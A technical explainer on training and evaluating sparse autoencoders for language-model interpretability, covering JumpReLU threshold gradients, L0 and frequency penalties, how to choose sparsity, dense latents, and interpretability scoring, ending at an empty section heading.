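A training batch almost never contains an input exactly at the threshold, so the conditional average and the density must both be estimated from nearby inputs. The standard method is kernel density estimation. Its simplest version counts the samples in a narrow window around the threshold, then divides that count by the total number of samples and by the window's width. If 12 of 4,000 pre-activations fall in a window 0.01 wide, the estimated density is 12 / (4,000 × 0.01) = 0.3.

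Rajamanoharan and colleagues get such an estimate out of ordinary backpropagation with a straight-through estimator. The forward computation stays as it is, and in the backward pass a substitute derivative takes the place of one that is zero or undefined. They use two substitutes:

∂JumpReLU(z)/∂θ := −(θ/ε) K((z − θ)/ε)

∂H(z − θ)/∂θ := −(1/ε) K((z − θ)/ε)

K is 1 if z lies within ε/2 of θ and 0 otherwise, where ε is the bandwidth. As θ rises past z, the true step function drops abruptly from 1 to 0, while the substitute spreads this drop evenly over a window of width ε. The JumpReLU's output drops from θ to 0, so its substitute has an extra factor of θ.

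The chain rule does the rest. The derivative of the squared error with respect to the latent's value is −2dᵢ · (x − x̂). Multiplying this by the first substitute and adding λ times the second gives (Iᵢ(x) − λ)/ε for an input inside the window and zero for any other. The average over a batch of N inputs is

(1/(Nε)) Σ (Iᵢ(x) − λ) K((πᵢ(x) − θᵢ)/ε)

This is a kernel density estimate of the gradient of the average loss. It multiplies the average of Iᵢ − λ over the inputs in the window by an estimate of the density, which is the number of those inputs divided by Nε.

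The code doesn't need to handle the jump separately. The latent is on for inputs slightly above the threshold and off for inputs slightly below it. When there are about equally many of each, their errors average to roughly the halfway error that the formula requires.

### One update by hand

Take a latent with θ = 0.3 and λ = 0.04, its encoder row equal to its decoder column, and an unrealistically large bandwidth of 0.1. The window runs from 0.25 to 0.35. In a batch of ten inputs, suppose that two have pre-activations in the window and that both contain only this latent's direction:

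| Pre-activation | Latent | d · (x − x̂) | I | I − λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | off | 0.27 | 0.162 | 0.122 |
| 0.33 | on | 0 | 0 | −0.04 |

The last column adds up to 0.082. Dividing by Nε = 10 × 0.1 = 1 gives a gradient of 0.082. Because the gradient is positive, one step of plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the threshold from 0.3 to 0.2918, towards the optimum of 0.2. The exact formula, with the estimated density of 2, gives a gradient of (0.09 − 0.04) × 2 = 0.1.

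A false positive now replaces one of the eight distant inputs. Its pre-activation is 0.32, but the other latents already reconstruct the input perfectly, so this latent adds an unneeded 0.32 of its direction. Then d · (x − x̂) is −0.32, I is −0.192 and I − λ is −0.232. The gradient becomes −0.15, and the same learning rate raises the threshold to 0.315.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues train the logarithm of the threshold θ, which keeps θ positive. They also pass the pre-activations through a ReLU before applying the threshold, because the window around a very small threshold can extend below zero, and negative pre-activations would then distort the gradient estimate. They update the parameters with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's gradient by its recent typical size.

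### Choosing the bandwidth

A bandwidth that is too small makes the gradient noisy. With ε = 0.01, the window in the toy batch would run from 0.295 to 0.305 and contain no inputs, so the threshold would not move. On the rare batch where an input lands in the window, the factor 1/ε makes its effect ten times as large as with ε = 0.1.

A bandwidth that is too large biases the threshold, because the window then includes inputs that a small change in θ would not affect. If pre-activations in the one-latent example are spread evenly around the threshold, the average of I in the window is θ² − θε/4 instead of θ², so the threshold settles too high. With λ = 0.04, it settles at 0.213 for a bandwidth of 0.1 and at 0.256 for a bandwidth of 0.4, instead of at 0.2. For a bandwidth of 0.001, the error is about 0.0001.

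Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried a range of values and found that 0.001 worked well across models, layers and sites after they scaled the activations to a mean squared length of 1. They also started every threshold at 0.001. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a later collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, used both values in all its training runs.

A bandwidth this small makes the threshold's gradient estimates noisy. Suppose a latent is active on 1% of tokens, or about 41 in a batch of 4,096, and its pre-activations are spread over a range of 0.1. A window 0.001 wide would contain one of them every two or three batches. In the comments on *JumpReLU SAEs + Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, the post that announced the method, Rajamanoharan confirmed that hardly any activations fall in the window, even for the most frequent latents. The SAEs seem to train well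 anyway, probably because each update moves the threshold only slightly and the noise averages out over many steps. Larger batches and momentum, which should both reduce noise, did not noticeably help when the number of training tokens stayed the same.

The shape of the window also matters little, since triangular, Gaussian and other smooth kernels gave similar results to the rectangular one. Rajamanoharan thought that giving each latent its own bandwidth would be more promising, because a single bandwidth is probably too narrow for some latents and too wide for others. This would need a reliable way to adapt the bandwidths during training.

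### What trains the other weights

The L0 penalty is also flat with respect to the pre-activations, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues leave that derivative at zero, so λ enters only the threshold gradients. The encoder and decoder weights and biases learn from the squared error alone, through whichever latents are active. No part of the loss pushes active values down, so the cause of shrinkage in L1-trained SAEs is absent.

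This leaves out part of the gradient. Lowering a latent's encoder bias by 0.01 switches it off on the same inputs as raising its threshold by 0.01, so the average loss also depends on the bias through the jump. According to Rajamanoharan's comments, the team tried adding substitute derivatives for the encoder too, but this worked less well than using them only for the thresholds. Rajamanoharan also recalled that pairing the JumpReLU with an L1 penalty gave a worse trade-off than the L0 penalty, and one not significantly better than that of Gated SAEs. That would mean much of the improvement comes from the penalty and not just the activation function, but the comments give no figures for either experiment.

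### Aiming at a chosen L0

With the loss above, the L0 of the finished SAE is hard to predict from λ. Anyone who wants an SAE with an L0 of 50 has to train several and see where they end up. Since the straight-through estimator works for other functions of the count as well, Rajamanoharan and colleagues also tried a penalty with a target L₀*:

λ (‖f(x)‖₀ / L₀* − 1)²

A penalty for deviating from a target L0 raises the thresholds when too many latents are active and lowers them when too few are. SAEs trained with this penalty at λ = 1 on the residual stream after layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B had an L0 close to their targets. Their trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction was similar to that of SAEs trained with the ordinary L0 penalty.

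McDougall and colleagues trained the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs with a different scaling:

λ (2/L₀*) (‖f(x)‖₀ − L₀*)²

When the count is twice the target, the factor 2/L₀* makes the sparsity gradient four times that of the ordinary L0 penalty, although they explain the factor as making the two roughly match. The derivative of the penalty with respect to the count is 4λ(‖f(x)‖₀ − L₀*)/L₀*, which is 4λ at twice the target, whereas the ordinary penalty has a derivative of λ. A factor of 1/(2L₀*) would give exactly λ. The mismatch may be a mistake in the write-up, and since it is a constant, it only changes what a given λ means. But anyone using the formula with a value of λ tuned for the ordinary penalty would get four times the intended gradient at that point.

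The two quadratic forms also need very different values of λ. For the same λ, the Gemma Scope 2 penalty is 2L₀* times as large as the 2024 one, or 200 times as large when the target L₀* is 100.

As written, both formulas apply to each token separately, so the average penalty depends on the variance of the count across tokens as well as its mean. This favours SAEs that use about the same number of latents on every token. Averaging the count over the batch before squaring would remove the dependence on variance.

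An SAE can also miss the L0 target set in its loss. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports experiments that add random noise to the pre-activations of JumpReLU SAEs trained with the 2024 quadratic penalty and a target of 256. At the two highest noise levels, L0 fell to 122 and 203 because the noise pushed pre-activations below the thresholds faster than the penalty could lower the thresholds. At another noise level, L0 was 30% above the target.

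### TopK and BatchTopK

TopK SAEs avoid the problem by keeping the K largest pre-activations on each token, which fixes the L0 at K. They need no sparsity penalty, λ or thresholds. The drawback is that every token gets the same number of latents, even if it needs fewer.

BatchTopK SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2024, relax this by choosing the largest pre-activations across a whole batch, K times as many as there are tokens. Suppose K is 2 and two tokens have these pre-activations:

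| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Token B | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.6 |

If the largest latent activations are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on token A and 0.6 and 0.05 on token B, TopK with k = 2 drops the 0.7 and keeps the 0.05. BatchTopK keeps the four largest values across both tokens, three from A and one from B, which amounts to a single cut-off for all latents. A JumpReLU SAE can make the same selection with every threshold at 0.2, but it can also give each latent a different threshold. If 0.7 is typical interference for latent 3, its threshold can rise to 0.75 without affecting the other latents.

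In principle, JumpReLU SAEs are therefore the most flexible of the three. They also take little compute to run, since each latent's pre-activation is only compared with its own threshold, while TopK requires a partial sort of all the pre-activations. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used a fast approximate sort for their TopK SAEs after checking that it gave similar results to an exact one.

### The 2024 fidelity comparison

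Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested the method by training JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs with 131,072 latents on Gemma 2 9B activations from the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs at layers 9, 20 and 31. They trained every SAE on 8 billion tokens, by which point the training curves had flattened. For each design, they varied λ or K and plotted delta LM loss against L0.

At a given L0, the JumpReLU SAEs consistently had a lower delta LM loss than the Gated SAEs, and they did as well as the TopK SAEs or, often, slightly better. The JumpReLU SAEs had few dead latents without any special measures, while the TopK SAEs used an auxiliary loss to reduce the number of dead latents. In Gated SAEs trained with their original loss, around 40% of latents were dead at layer 20 despite periodic re-initialisation.

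The comparison seems careful. The TopK baseline included its recommended auxiliary loss, and one of the two Gated baselines used the penalty that weights each value by the length of its decoder column. But the researchers tested their own method on one model, and they called the improvement mild. Unpublished preliminary experiments on the Pythia models gave very similar results. The JumpReLU SAEs had more dense latents than the Gated ones, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledged that removing the dense latents might move the JumpReLU curves back towards the Gated ones. In human and automated ratings, the latents of all three designs were about equally interpretable.

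The result still influenced later work. Lieberum and colleagues chose JumpReLU for Gemma Scope on the grounds that it gave slightly better reconstruction at the same sparsity. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the same reason for using JumpReLU and the L0 penalty on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, but it adds no independent evidence on how the designs compare.

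### A different ranking with less training

For the later benchmark *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. Among SAEs with about 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B and an L0 below 100, BatchTopK recovered the most loss, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated and plain ReLU SAEs. Most of these differences were small at an L0 between 100 and 500, although the ReLU SAEs still lagged behind.

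Differences in the amount of training may explain some of the disagreement with the 2024 comparison. Karvonen and colleagues used 500 million tokens in batches of 2,048, or about 244,000 updates, while Rajamanoharan and colleagues made almost two million updates. The post *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* describes the original recipe as very hard to use on a small budget. Its author found that L0 barely falls during the first billion tokens and raising λ seems to have no effect, so training looks broken, and that a successful run takes about two billion tokens. This is one practitioner's account, but it is consistent with the benchmark result.

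One possible reason is that the thresholds rise slowly. They start at 0.001, and with the 2024 learning rate of 7 × 10⁻⁵, Adam can change the logarithm of a threshold by only about 7 × 10⁻⁵ per update over a long run. Raising a threshold tenfold, to 0.01, would take at least 33,000 updates, or 135 million tokens, even if every batch pushed it in the same direction. Most batches contribute nothing because no input falls in the window. A larger λ doesn't help much early on, when the penalty dominates the threshold's gradient, because Adam divides out the gradient's size. Karvonen and colleagues used a learning rate about four times as high, so this can't fully explain their ranking.

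The benchmark is still useful. If BatchTopK reaches a good trade-off with a sixteenth of the tokens, that is a practical advantage, especially for researchers with limited compute.

### Anthropic's 2025 recipe

Anthropic's January 2025 recipe keeps the JumpReLU and its straight-through estimator but replaces the L0 penalty with a tanh penalty. It also passes gradients through the estimator to all the parameters, not just the thresholds. The penalty therefore also trains the encoder, which in the 2024 recipe learns only from the reconstruction error.

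The bandwidth is 2, on activations scaled to an average length of √n. On Gemma 2 9B's residual stream, √n is about 60, so the equivalent bandwidth for activations of length 1 is 0.033, 33 times the value in *Jumping Ahead*. The wider window includes many more inputs but increases bias. The thresholds also start higher, at about 1.1, or 0.018 for activations of length 1.

Another addition is a small penalty on silent latents, which Anthropic calls the pre-act loss:

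λ_P Σᵢ ReLU(θᵢ − fᵢ(x)) ‖dᵢ‖

with λ_P = 3 × 10⁻⁶. In *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), where Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use Anthropic's recipe, this loss acts on the pre-activation. A silent latent then has a gradient that pulls its pre-activation up towards the threshold, even if it never takes part in a reconstruction. Anthropic found this extremely helpful against dead latents. The encoder biases also start at values that make about 10,000 latents active on each input, and λ rises from zero over the whole of training.

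The same post that criticizes the original recipe reports that Anthropic's version is much easier to use. L0 responds to λ as it does with an L1 penalty, training needs far fewer tokens, and the method works even on small synthetic problems where the post's author had never managed to train the original. The post doesn't isolate which change is responsible. It is especially unclear whether passing gradients to all parameters helps, because Rajamanoharan's team had tried something similar and found it unhelpful. However, the two teams used different penalties and very different bandwidths, so their findings need not conflict.

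Once JumpReLU SAEs train properly, they seem to perform about as well as BatchTopK. In the post's comparison at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, which used 16 latents at a time to predict labelled concepts, Anthropic-style JumpReLU did better than BatchTopK when L0 was high. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) compared the two in a more controlled test, using synthetic activations made from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. The SAEs had 4,096 latents and were trained at an L0 between 15 and 45, with five random seeds for each setting. The two designs were nearly identical at detecting features at an L0 of 20 and 25, and very close in how well they recovered the feature directions and reconstructed the activations.

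The synthetic features include correlations and hierarchies, but they are linear directions by construction, so the test can't rule out a difference on real language models. Still, it suggests that separate thresholds have less of an advantage over a single cut-off than one might expect. Ease of training and control over L0 probably matter more in choosing between them than the remaining difference in fidelity.

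## How many latents should be active at once

All the training methods so far leave the researcher to choose L0, whether through λ, K or a target. Researchers usually treat the choice as a matter of preference, because lowering L0 gives simpler codes but worse reconstructions. Since 2025, however, some have made a serious argument that certain values of L0 are wrong.

### The sparsity–reconstruction curve

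To draw the curve, researchers train several SAEs on the same language model and site, with the same dictionary width, varying only λ, K or the target L0. They then plot each SAE's reconstruction error (FVU or delta LM loss) against its average L0. Plotting against L0 rather than λ makes different methods comparable, because the same λ has different effects under an L1 and an L0 penalty.

The curve of reconstruction error against the number of active latents usually falls steeply and then flattens. Take the activation 3d₁ + 2d₂ + d₃, with the three directions at right angles and a squared length of 14. The best codes with one, two and three latents leave squared errors of 5, 1 and 0. An L0 penalty with λ = 2 would therefore activate two latents, because the second reduces the error by 4 and the third by only 1, while each adds 2 to the penalty. In effect, choosing λ selects the point where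 the curve has a particular slope, while choosing K or a target L0 sets the number of active latents directly.

A method whose curve lies below another's reconstructs better with the same number of active latents, or equally well with fewer. The gap can depend heavily on L0, as it did in the SAEBench comparison.

The sparse end of a curve may also partly reflect too little training. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025), dead latents in TopK SAEs took much longer to revive at low K, especially in wide dictionaries. Some of the sparsest SAEs still had dead latents when the data ran out.

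Even a fair comparison only shows which method reconstructs better. When L0 is too low, the method that reconstructs better can find worse directions.

### How a wrong dictionary can win

Suppose the activations contain two features at right angles, each with strength 1 when present. They are positively correlated, and the average token contains 1.2 of them. The SAE has two latents and can activate only one per token.

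The true dictionary has one latent for each feature. A mixed dictionary keeps the first latent but points the second halfway between the two features, at (0.707, 0.707). On each token, the SAE activates whichever latent reconstructs it better:

| Token contains | Share of tokens | Squared error, true dictionary | Squared error, mixed dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature only | 30% | 0 | 0 |
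| Second feature only | 10% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both | 40% | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.40 | 0.05 |

The mixed dictionary has an eighth of the true dictionary's error, although none of its latents represents only the second feature. If the SAE could activate two latents on a token, the true dictionary would have no error, so the mixed one would lose its advantage.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a more general version in *Sparse but Wrong*. They consider features at right angles and a TopK SAE without biases. If some tokens contain more than K features, the true dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the reconstruction error. Suppose latent i is active with value mᵢ on a token where feature j is present with strength mⱼ but its own latent is left out. The error from this omission is mⱼ². Tilting latent i's direction by a small amount ε towards feature j changes it to

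(mⱼ − εmᵢ)² / (1 + ε²) ≈ mⱼ² − 2εmᵢmⱼ

On tokens where feature j is absent or has its own latent active, the tilt adds an error proportional to ε². With strengths of 1 and ε = 0.01, the tilt reduces the error by 0.02 on each token where feature j is present but its latent is inactive, and adds at most 0.0002 on any other token. A small enough tilt therefore always lowers the average error, and gradient descent will move away from the true dictionary even if training starts there.

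### Too low and too high in toy models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this on synthetic activations with five features, each present 40% of the time, for a true L0 of 2. The first feature was correlated with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five directions. They then started an SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four features picked up a component of the first, with the same sign as the correlation. This mixing did not occur when the features were uncorrelated.

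This last result doesn't quite match the proof, which implies a tilt towards any feature that is sometimes left out, even an uncorrelated one. The decoder bias probably explains the difference. It can supply the average amount of an omitted feature, so a latent only has to correct for how much more or less of that feature is present when the latent is active.

The negative components make latents especially hard to interpret. Most topics in language rarely occur together, so a latent for French poetry could contain a small negative "Harry Potter" component. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that such mixtures contribute to the disappointing results of steering, in which researchers add a latent's direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour.

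They also used a larger toy model with 50 randomly correlated features in 100 dimensions and a true L0 of 11. At an L0 of 5, every latent in the trained SAE was affected, but its mean squared error was 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of the true dictionary restricted to the same L0. At an L0 of 18, some latents mixed features, but many were still correct. The damage may be milder here because the true dictionary already reconstructs everything when more latents can be active than there are features present, so the SAE can't reduce its reconstruction error by moving away from it. But other dictionaries may reconstruct just as well, so reconstruction error alone doesn't favor the true one.

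Errors from too low an L0 were also harder to undo. SAEs that began training at an L0 of 20 and moved gradually to 11 learned the correct features, but those that began at 2 kept many incorrect latents even after they reached 11.

The right L0 also depends on the dictionary width. When the SAE had only 25 latents for the 50 features, the best L0 was about 7.6, which is the average number of the 25 most common features present at once. Even at that L0, the latents still mixed features, because having too few latents causes a similar kind of mixing, called feature hedging. If this carries over to language models, then when a narrow and a wide SAE are compared at the same L0, that L0 may be wrong for at least one of them.

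Below the true L0, the sparsity–reconstruction curve is an unreliable way to rank training methods, because a method that recovered the true dictionary would score worse than one that mixed features. The true dictionary doesn't have this disadvantage at or above the true L0. But nobody knows the true L0 of a language model's activations, or whether they have a single one.

### A diagnostic that needs no known features

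*Sparse but Wrong* proposes looking for mixing in the decoder. The measure, c_dec, is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder columns:

c_dec = (2 / (M(M − 1))) Σ_{i<j} |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)|

If many latents contain some of the same feature, their columns become more alike. If two otherwise perpendicular columns each have a cosine of 0.3 with a shared feature, they have a cosine of 0.09 with each other. For comparison, random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.017. To choose L0, one trains SAEs at a range of L0 values and looks for the lowest c_dec. In the 50-feature toy model, the minimum was at the true L0 of 11. It stayed close to 11 when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the features overlap by fitting them into 40 dimensions.

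JumpReLU SAEs trained with Anthropic's recipe gave much the same curve. Their L0 stayed close to 11 over a wide range of λ, which suggests that this recipe makes it easier to get near the right L0 by accident.

### Gemma and Llama

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-1B. They didn't know the true features, so they compared c_dec with results on more than 100 sparse probing tasks, which measure how well a few latents predict a labelled concept. On Llama, c_dec had a clear minimum, but on layer 5 of Gemma it was nearly flat over a long range of L0 and rose sharply only at low L0. In both cases, the bend just before the sharp rise was at an L0 of about 200, where probing also worked best.

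They estimated the right L0 at layer 12 of Gemma to be 200 to 250. Most of the open SAEs they found on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, had an L0 below 100, including many for larger models. They concluded that most SAEs in common use are too sparse.

That conclusion may well be right, but the evidence for it is weaker than the toy results because it comes from only a few layers of two small models. Good probing performance also doesn't prove that the latents are clean, since it only requires that a few latents together carry the relevant information. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that c_dec is better at ruling out L0 values that are clearly too low than at finding an exact optimum, and that it tracks probing performance less well at high L0.

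The correct L0 may not be the same for all latents. At an L0 of 750 on layer 12, the distribution of projections onto the decoder columns suggested that some latents had become cleaner and others more mixed. BatchTopK can't correct this because it applies one cut-off to the whole dictionary, but JumpReLU can because it learns a separate threshold for each latent. JumpReLU SAEs did much better than BatchTopK SAEs at probing when L0 was high.

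Results from Gemma Scope 2 are harder to reconcile with the argument. McDougall and colleagues plotted automated interpretability scores for SAEs on Gemma 3 1B's residual stream and found that a higher L0 improved reconstruction without significantly affecting the scores. If a low L0 badly damaged every latent, we might expect lower scores. However, the scores measure whether an explanation predicts when a latent activates, while the mixing in the toy models appeared in the decoder directions. A latent could therefore score well and still add the wrong direction to the reconstruction.

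Chanin and Garriga-Alonso have since built a comparison with a known L0 into their 2026 benchmark, SynthSAEBench. They set the true L0 of its synthetic activations at 34, then record each SAE's L0 and the precision and recall of its latents as detectors of the known features. This makes it easy to test a method at, above and below the right L0, but it can't establish the right L0 for a language model.

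### Dense latents

Average L0 doesn't show how activity is distributed across the dictionary. It is the sum of all the latents' activation frequencies, so a few very frequent latents can account for much of it.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues found in 2024 that fewer than 0.06% of the latents in a JumpReLU SAE of width 131,072 were active on more than 10% of tokens. That is at most 78 latents. If there were 78, each active on 10% to 50% of tokens, they would add between 8 and 39 to L0. These dense latents tended to be less interpretable than the others, although they became more interpretable in sparser SAEs.

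Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that dense latents reflect signals present in the residual stream on a large share of tokens, rather than an artifact of training. They trained TopK SAEs on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the activations, and trained new SAEs on what was left. The new SAEs had almost no dense latents. When the researchers instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared as before. Training for longer didn't reduce the number of dense latents either.

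The experiment is good evidence that dense latents depend on something in the activations, but it doesn't show that each one corresponds to a feature. An SAE might cover a subspace that is nearly always active with directions that have no individual meaning, and removing the subspace would still make those latents disappear.

The geometry of the dense latents supports the idea that they track real quantities. Most of those active on more than 30% of tokens come in pairs whose encoder rows point in nearly opposite directions, as do their decoder columns. Latents can't be negative, so an SAE needs two of them to represent a quantity that varies in both directions around a typical value.

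Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, works out when a pair of opposite latents is optimal for a single variable under an L1 penalty. When the penalty is small, the best decoder bias is the variable's median, so a variable gets two latents if it is above its minimum more than half the time. Suppose the variable takes the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally often. With a bias of 0, one latent can represent it, and the latent's activations add up to 10 across the five values. With a bias of 2, two opposite latents represent the deviations −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and their activations add up to only 6. If the values are instead 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2, the median is already the minimum and one latent is enough.

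This fits the observation that dense latents rarely exceed a frequency of 50%. But the derivation assumes an L1 penalty, and the pairs were observed in SAEs that used JumpReLU or TopK, so the 50% threshold may not apply exactly. The derivation also implies that a pair can result from the SAE's design even when the signal behind it is real.

Sun and colleagues also studied what the dense latents in Gemma Scope represent. Some track a token's position in its sentence, paragraph or context. For about 40% of the dense latents at layer 25, more than a fifth of the encoder row's length lies in ten directions that have little direct effect on which token the model predicts. Removing one pair of these latents lowered the entropy of the model's predictions, so the pair seems to regulate the model's confidence. Another 20% promote or suppress next tokens that begin with a particular letter.

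Some dense latents in the middle layers seem to have no fixed meaning. One pair tracked casino facts and the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare and a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model along 11 such pairs and asked a language-model judge which latent's examples the output resembled. The judge rated 2% to 5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. If these latents track whatever the current text is about, no single label will describe them, and low interpretability scores would be little evidence of whether the model uses them.

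Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and they think some of the rest may be noisy mixtures of sparse features. Both sides of the dispute are probably partly right, in that the residual stream contains dense signals but an SAE doesn't always represent them with meaningful latents.

### Penalising frequency

A JumpReLU SAE can be trained to avoid dense latents by penalizing latents for how often they are active. A latent's frequency in a batch is the average of its step function over that batch, so the straight-through estimator that trains the threshold through the L0 penalty also works for a frequency penalty. Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith introduced such a penalty in 2025 to replace the usual sparsity penalty. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues kept the quadratic L0 penalty as the main one and added a penalty on high-frequency latents only. With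 an aggressive setting, no latent was active on more than 10% of tokens across 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens.

One reason to do this is that rarer latents tend to be easier to explain. But in the SAEs for Gemma 3 1B, McDougall and colleagues found that frequent latents were only slightly less interpretable than rare ones.

If dense signals are real, they remain in the language model even when the SAE is trained with a frequency penalty. To represent a signal present on 40% of tokens with latents that are each active on at most 10%, the SAE needs at least four latents, each covering a different part of the signal's range or a different set of contexts. Otherwise the signal ends up in the reconstruction error. Someone looking for a position or confidence signal might do better with an SAE trained without the penalty. For someone who wants a list of specific concepts, the penalty removes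 latents that would mostly be a distraction.

### Choosing a value in practice

The most common method is still to train a few SAEs and choose a point where the curve begins to flatten. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) is a typical example. It applies BatchTopK to a physics model and reports that K = 16 was chosen over 8 and 32 for its balance of fidelity and sparsity. This method is reasonable if the aim is a compact approximation, but the point where the curve flattens doesn't show how many features are present.

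A better procedure would add sparse probing or another test on the intended task, and use c_dec to rule out values that are too low. c_dec is most useful where labelled concepts are scarce, as in models of biology or chemistry. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried adjusting L0 automatically during training to minimise c_dec. This worked very well in toy models but took a lot of tuning on real language models. Their other experiments suggest that it is better to approach the final L0 from above. Gradually increasing λ at the start of training tends to do this anyway.

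Those who publish SAEs for others can avoid committing to one value. McDougall and colleagues released SAEs with target L0s of 10 and 100 at every layer, and of 10, 50 and 150 at four layers of each model. At a fixed width, changing L0 also changes how often the average latent is active:

| Target L0 | Average frequency, 16,384 latents | Average frequency, 262,144 latents | Activations to inspect in a 100-token text |
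|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.06% | 0.004% | 1,000 |
| 50 | 0.31% | 0.019% | 5,000 |
| 150 | 0.92% | 0.057% | 15,000 |

At an L0 of 10, a person can read every active latent on a token, which helps in tracing how a model reaches an answer. But the reconstruction also omits the most at this level, and the risk of mixed directions is greatest. An L0 of 150 preserves more of the activation but leaves fifteen times as many active latents to examine, many of which may matter little to the question. An L0 of 50 is an arbitrary compromise between the two.

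All three values are below the 200 or so that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated for Gemma 2 2B, although the right value for the Gemma 3 models could differ. For steering or detecting a concept, where the direction of each latent matters and nobody has to read the whole code, it makes sense to start with the SAE at 150 and switch to a sparser one only if the sparser one performs at least as well on the task.

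## How the interpretability of a latent is measured

Researchers who call a latent interpretable can mean four different things:

- The texts on which it activates most strongly share a theme.
- A written explanation predicts where it activates.
- It activates on every instance of the concept it is named after.
- Changing its value changes the language model's behaviour as the explanation implies.

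A latent can have some of these properties and lack the others. Most published scores measure only how well an explanation predicts activations.

### One latent, four tests

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of latents from SAEs on Pythia-6.9B. The three passages that most strongly activate one latent at layer 8 mention an Economic Development Transportation Fund, an Economic Development Authority and an Economic Development Corporation, and the latent is active on the word "Development" each time. A language model explained the latent as "nouns and phrases related to economic concepts, development, and business".

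The top passages clearly share a theme, but the explanation may still predict activations badly because it is much broader than the passages. If the latent responds only to the names of development bodies, a reader relying on the explanation would wrongly expect the latent to activate on "inflation" or "quarterly profit". A narrower explanation would predict better, so a low score can reflect a poor explanation rather than a problem with the latent.

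To test whether the latent covers its concept, one could collect 1,000 passages that name economic development bodies and count how many activate the latent. If only 400 do, anyone using the latent to find such passages would miss most of them.

One could test the latent's effect on behaviour by raising its value while the model generates text and checking whether the text turns to economic development. This test depends on the latent's decoder column, while the other three depend only on its encoder.

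### Human ratings

The simplest method is to show people texts that activate a latent and ask whether the texts have one thing in common. Rajamanoharan and colleagues did this in *Jumping Ahead* for JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 9B. The 81 SAEs covered the three designs at three layers, three sites and three levels of sparsity (an L0 near 20, 75 or 150). Five raters each judged one latent from every SAE, in random order and without knowing the design. The raters saw examples from the latent's whole range of activation and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" when asked whether the latent was mostly monosemantic.

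The ratings looked similar for all three designs, but each design received only 135 of the 405 ratings, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. If 60% of a design's latents received a "yes", the 95% margin of error would be about 8 percentage points. Five ratings per SAE are also too few to show whether any particular SAE is better than another.

### Simulation scoring

Automated methods can score far more latents. In simulation scoring, a language model writes an explanation of a latent, and the same model or another one then uses the explanation to predict the latent's value on every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true values.

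Suppose the economic development latent has the true values below, on a scale from 0 to 10. A judge with the broad explanation expects activity on "Economic" as well, while a judge with a narrower one expects it only on "Development":

| Token | True value | Broad explanation | Narrow explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Economic | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Development | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Authority | 6 | 4 | 0 |
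| met | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correlation | | 0.54 | 0.83 |

Correlation ignores scale, so predicting 5 instead of 10 on "Development" would still give the narrow explanation 0.83.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues used Google's Gemini Flash for both steps and scored 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs. The average correlation was slightly higher for JumpReLU than for Gated SAEs, an improvement they call small but notable. Correlations varied far more among latents within each design than the averages differed between designs, so the result gives little reason to prefer either design for its interpretability.

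They also scored a JumpReLU SAE with random weights on the layer 20 residual stream. It did much worse than the trained SAEs, but its average correlation was clearly above zero. Each of its latents is a random projection of the residual stream with low values set to zero. Some of a trained SAE's score may therefore come from structure that even a random projection captures, such as which token is present.

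The scores have two other weaknesses. Gemini Flash predicted activation values on the same passages it had used to write the explanation, although it couldn't see the true values while predicting. An explanation that listed the words in those passages could therefore score well without applying to new text. The comparison also pooled SAEs with very different levels of sparsity, which could hide differences between designs at a given L0.

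### Detection scoring

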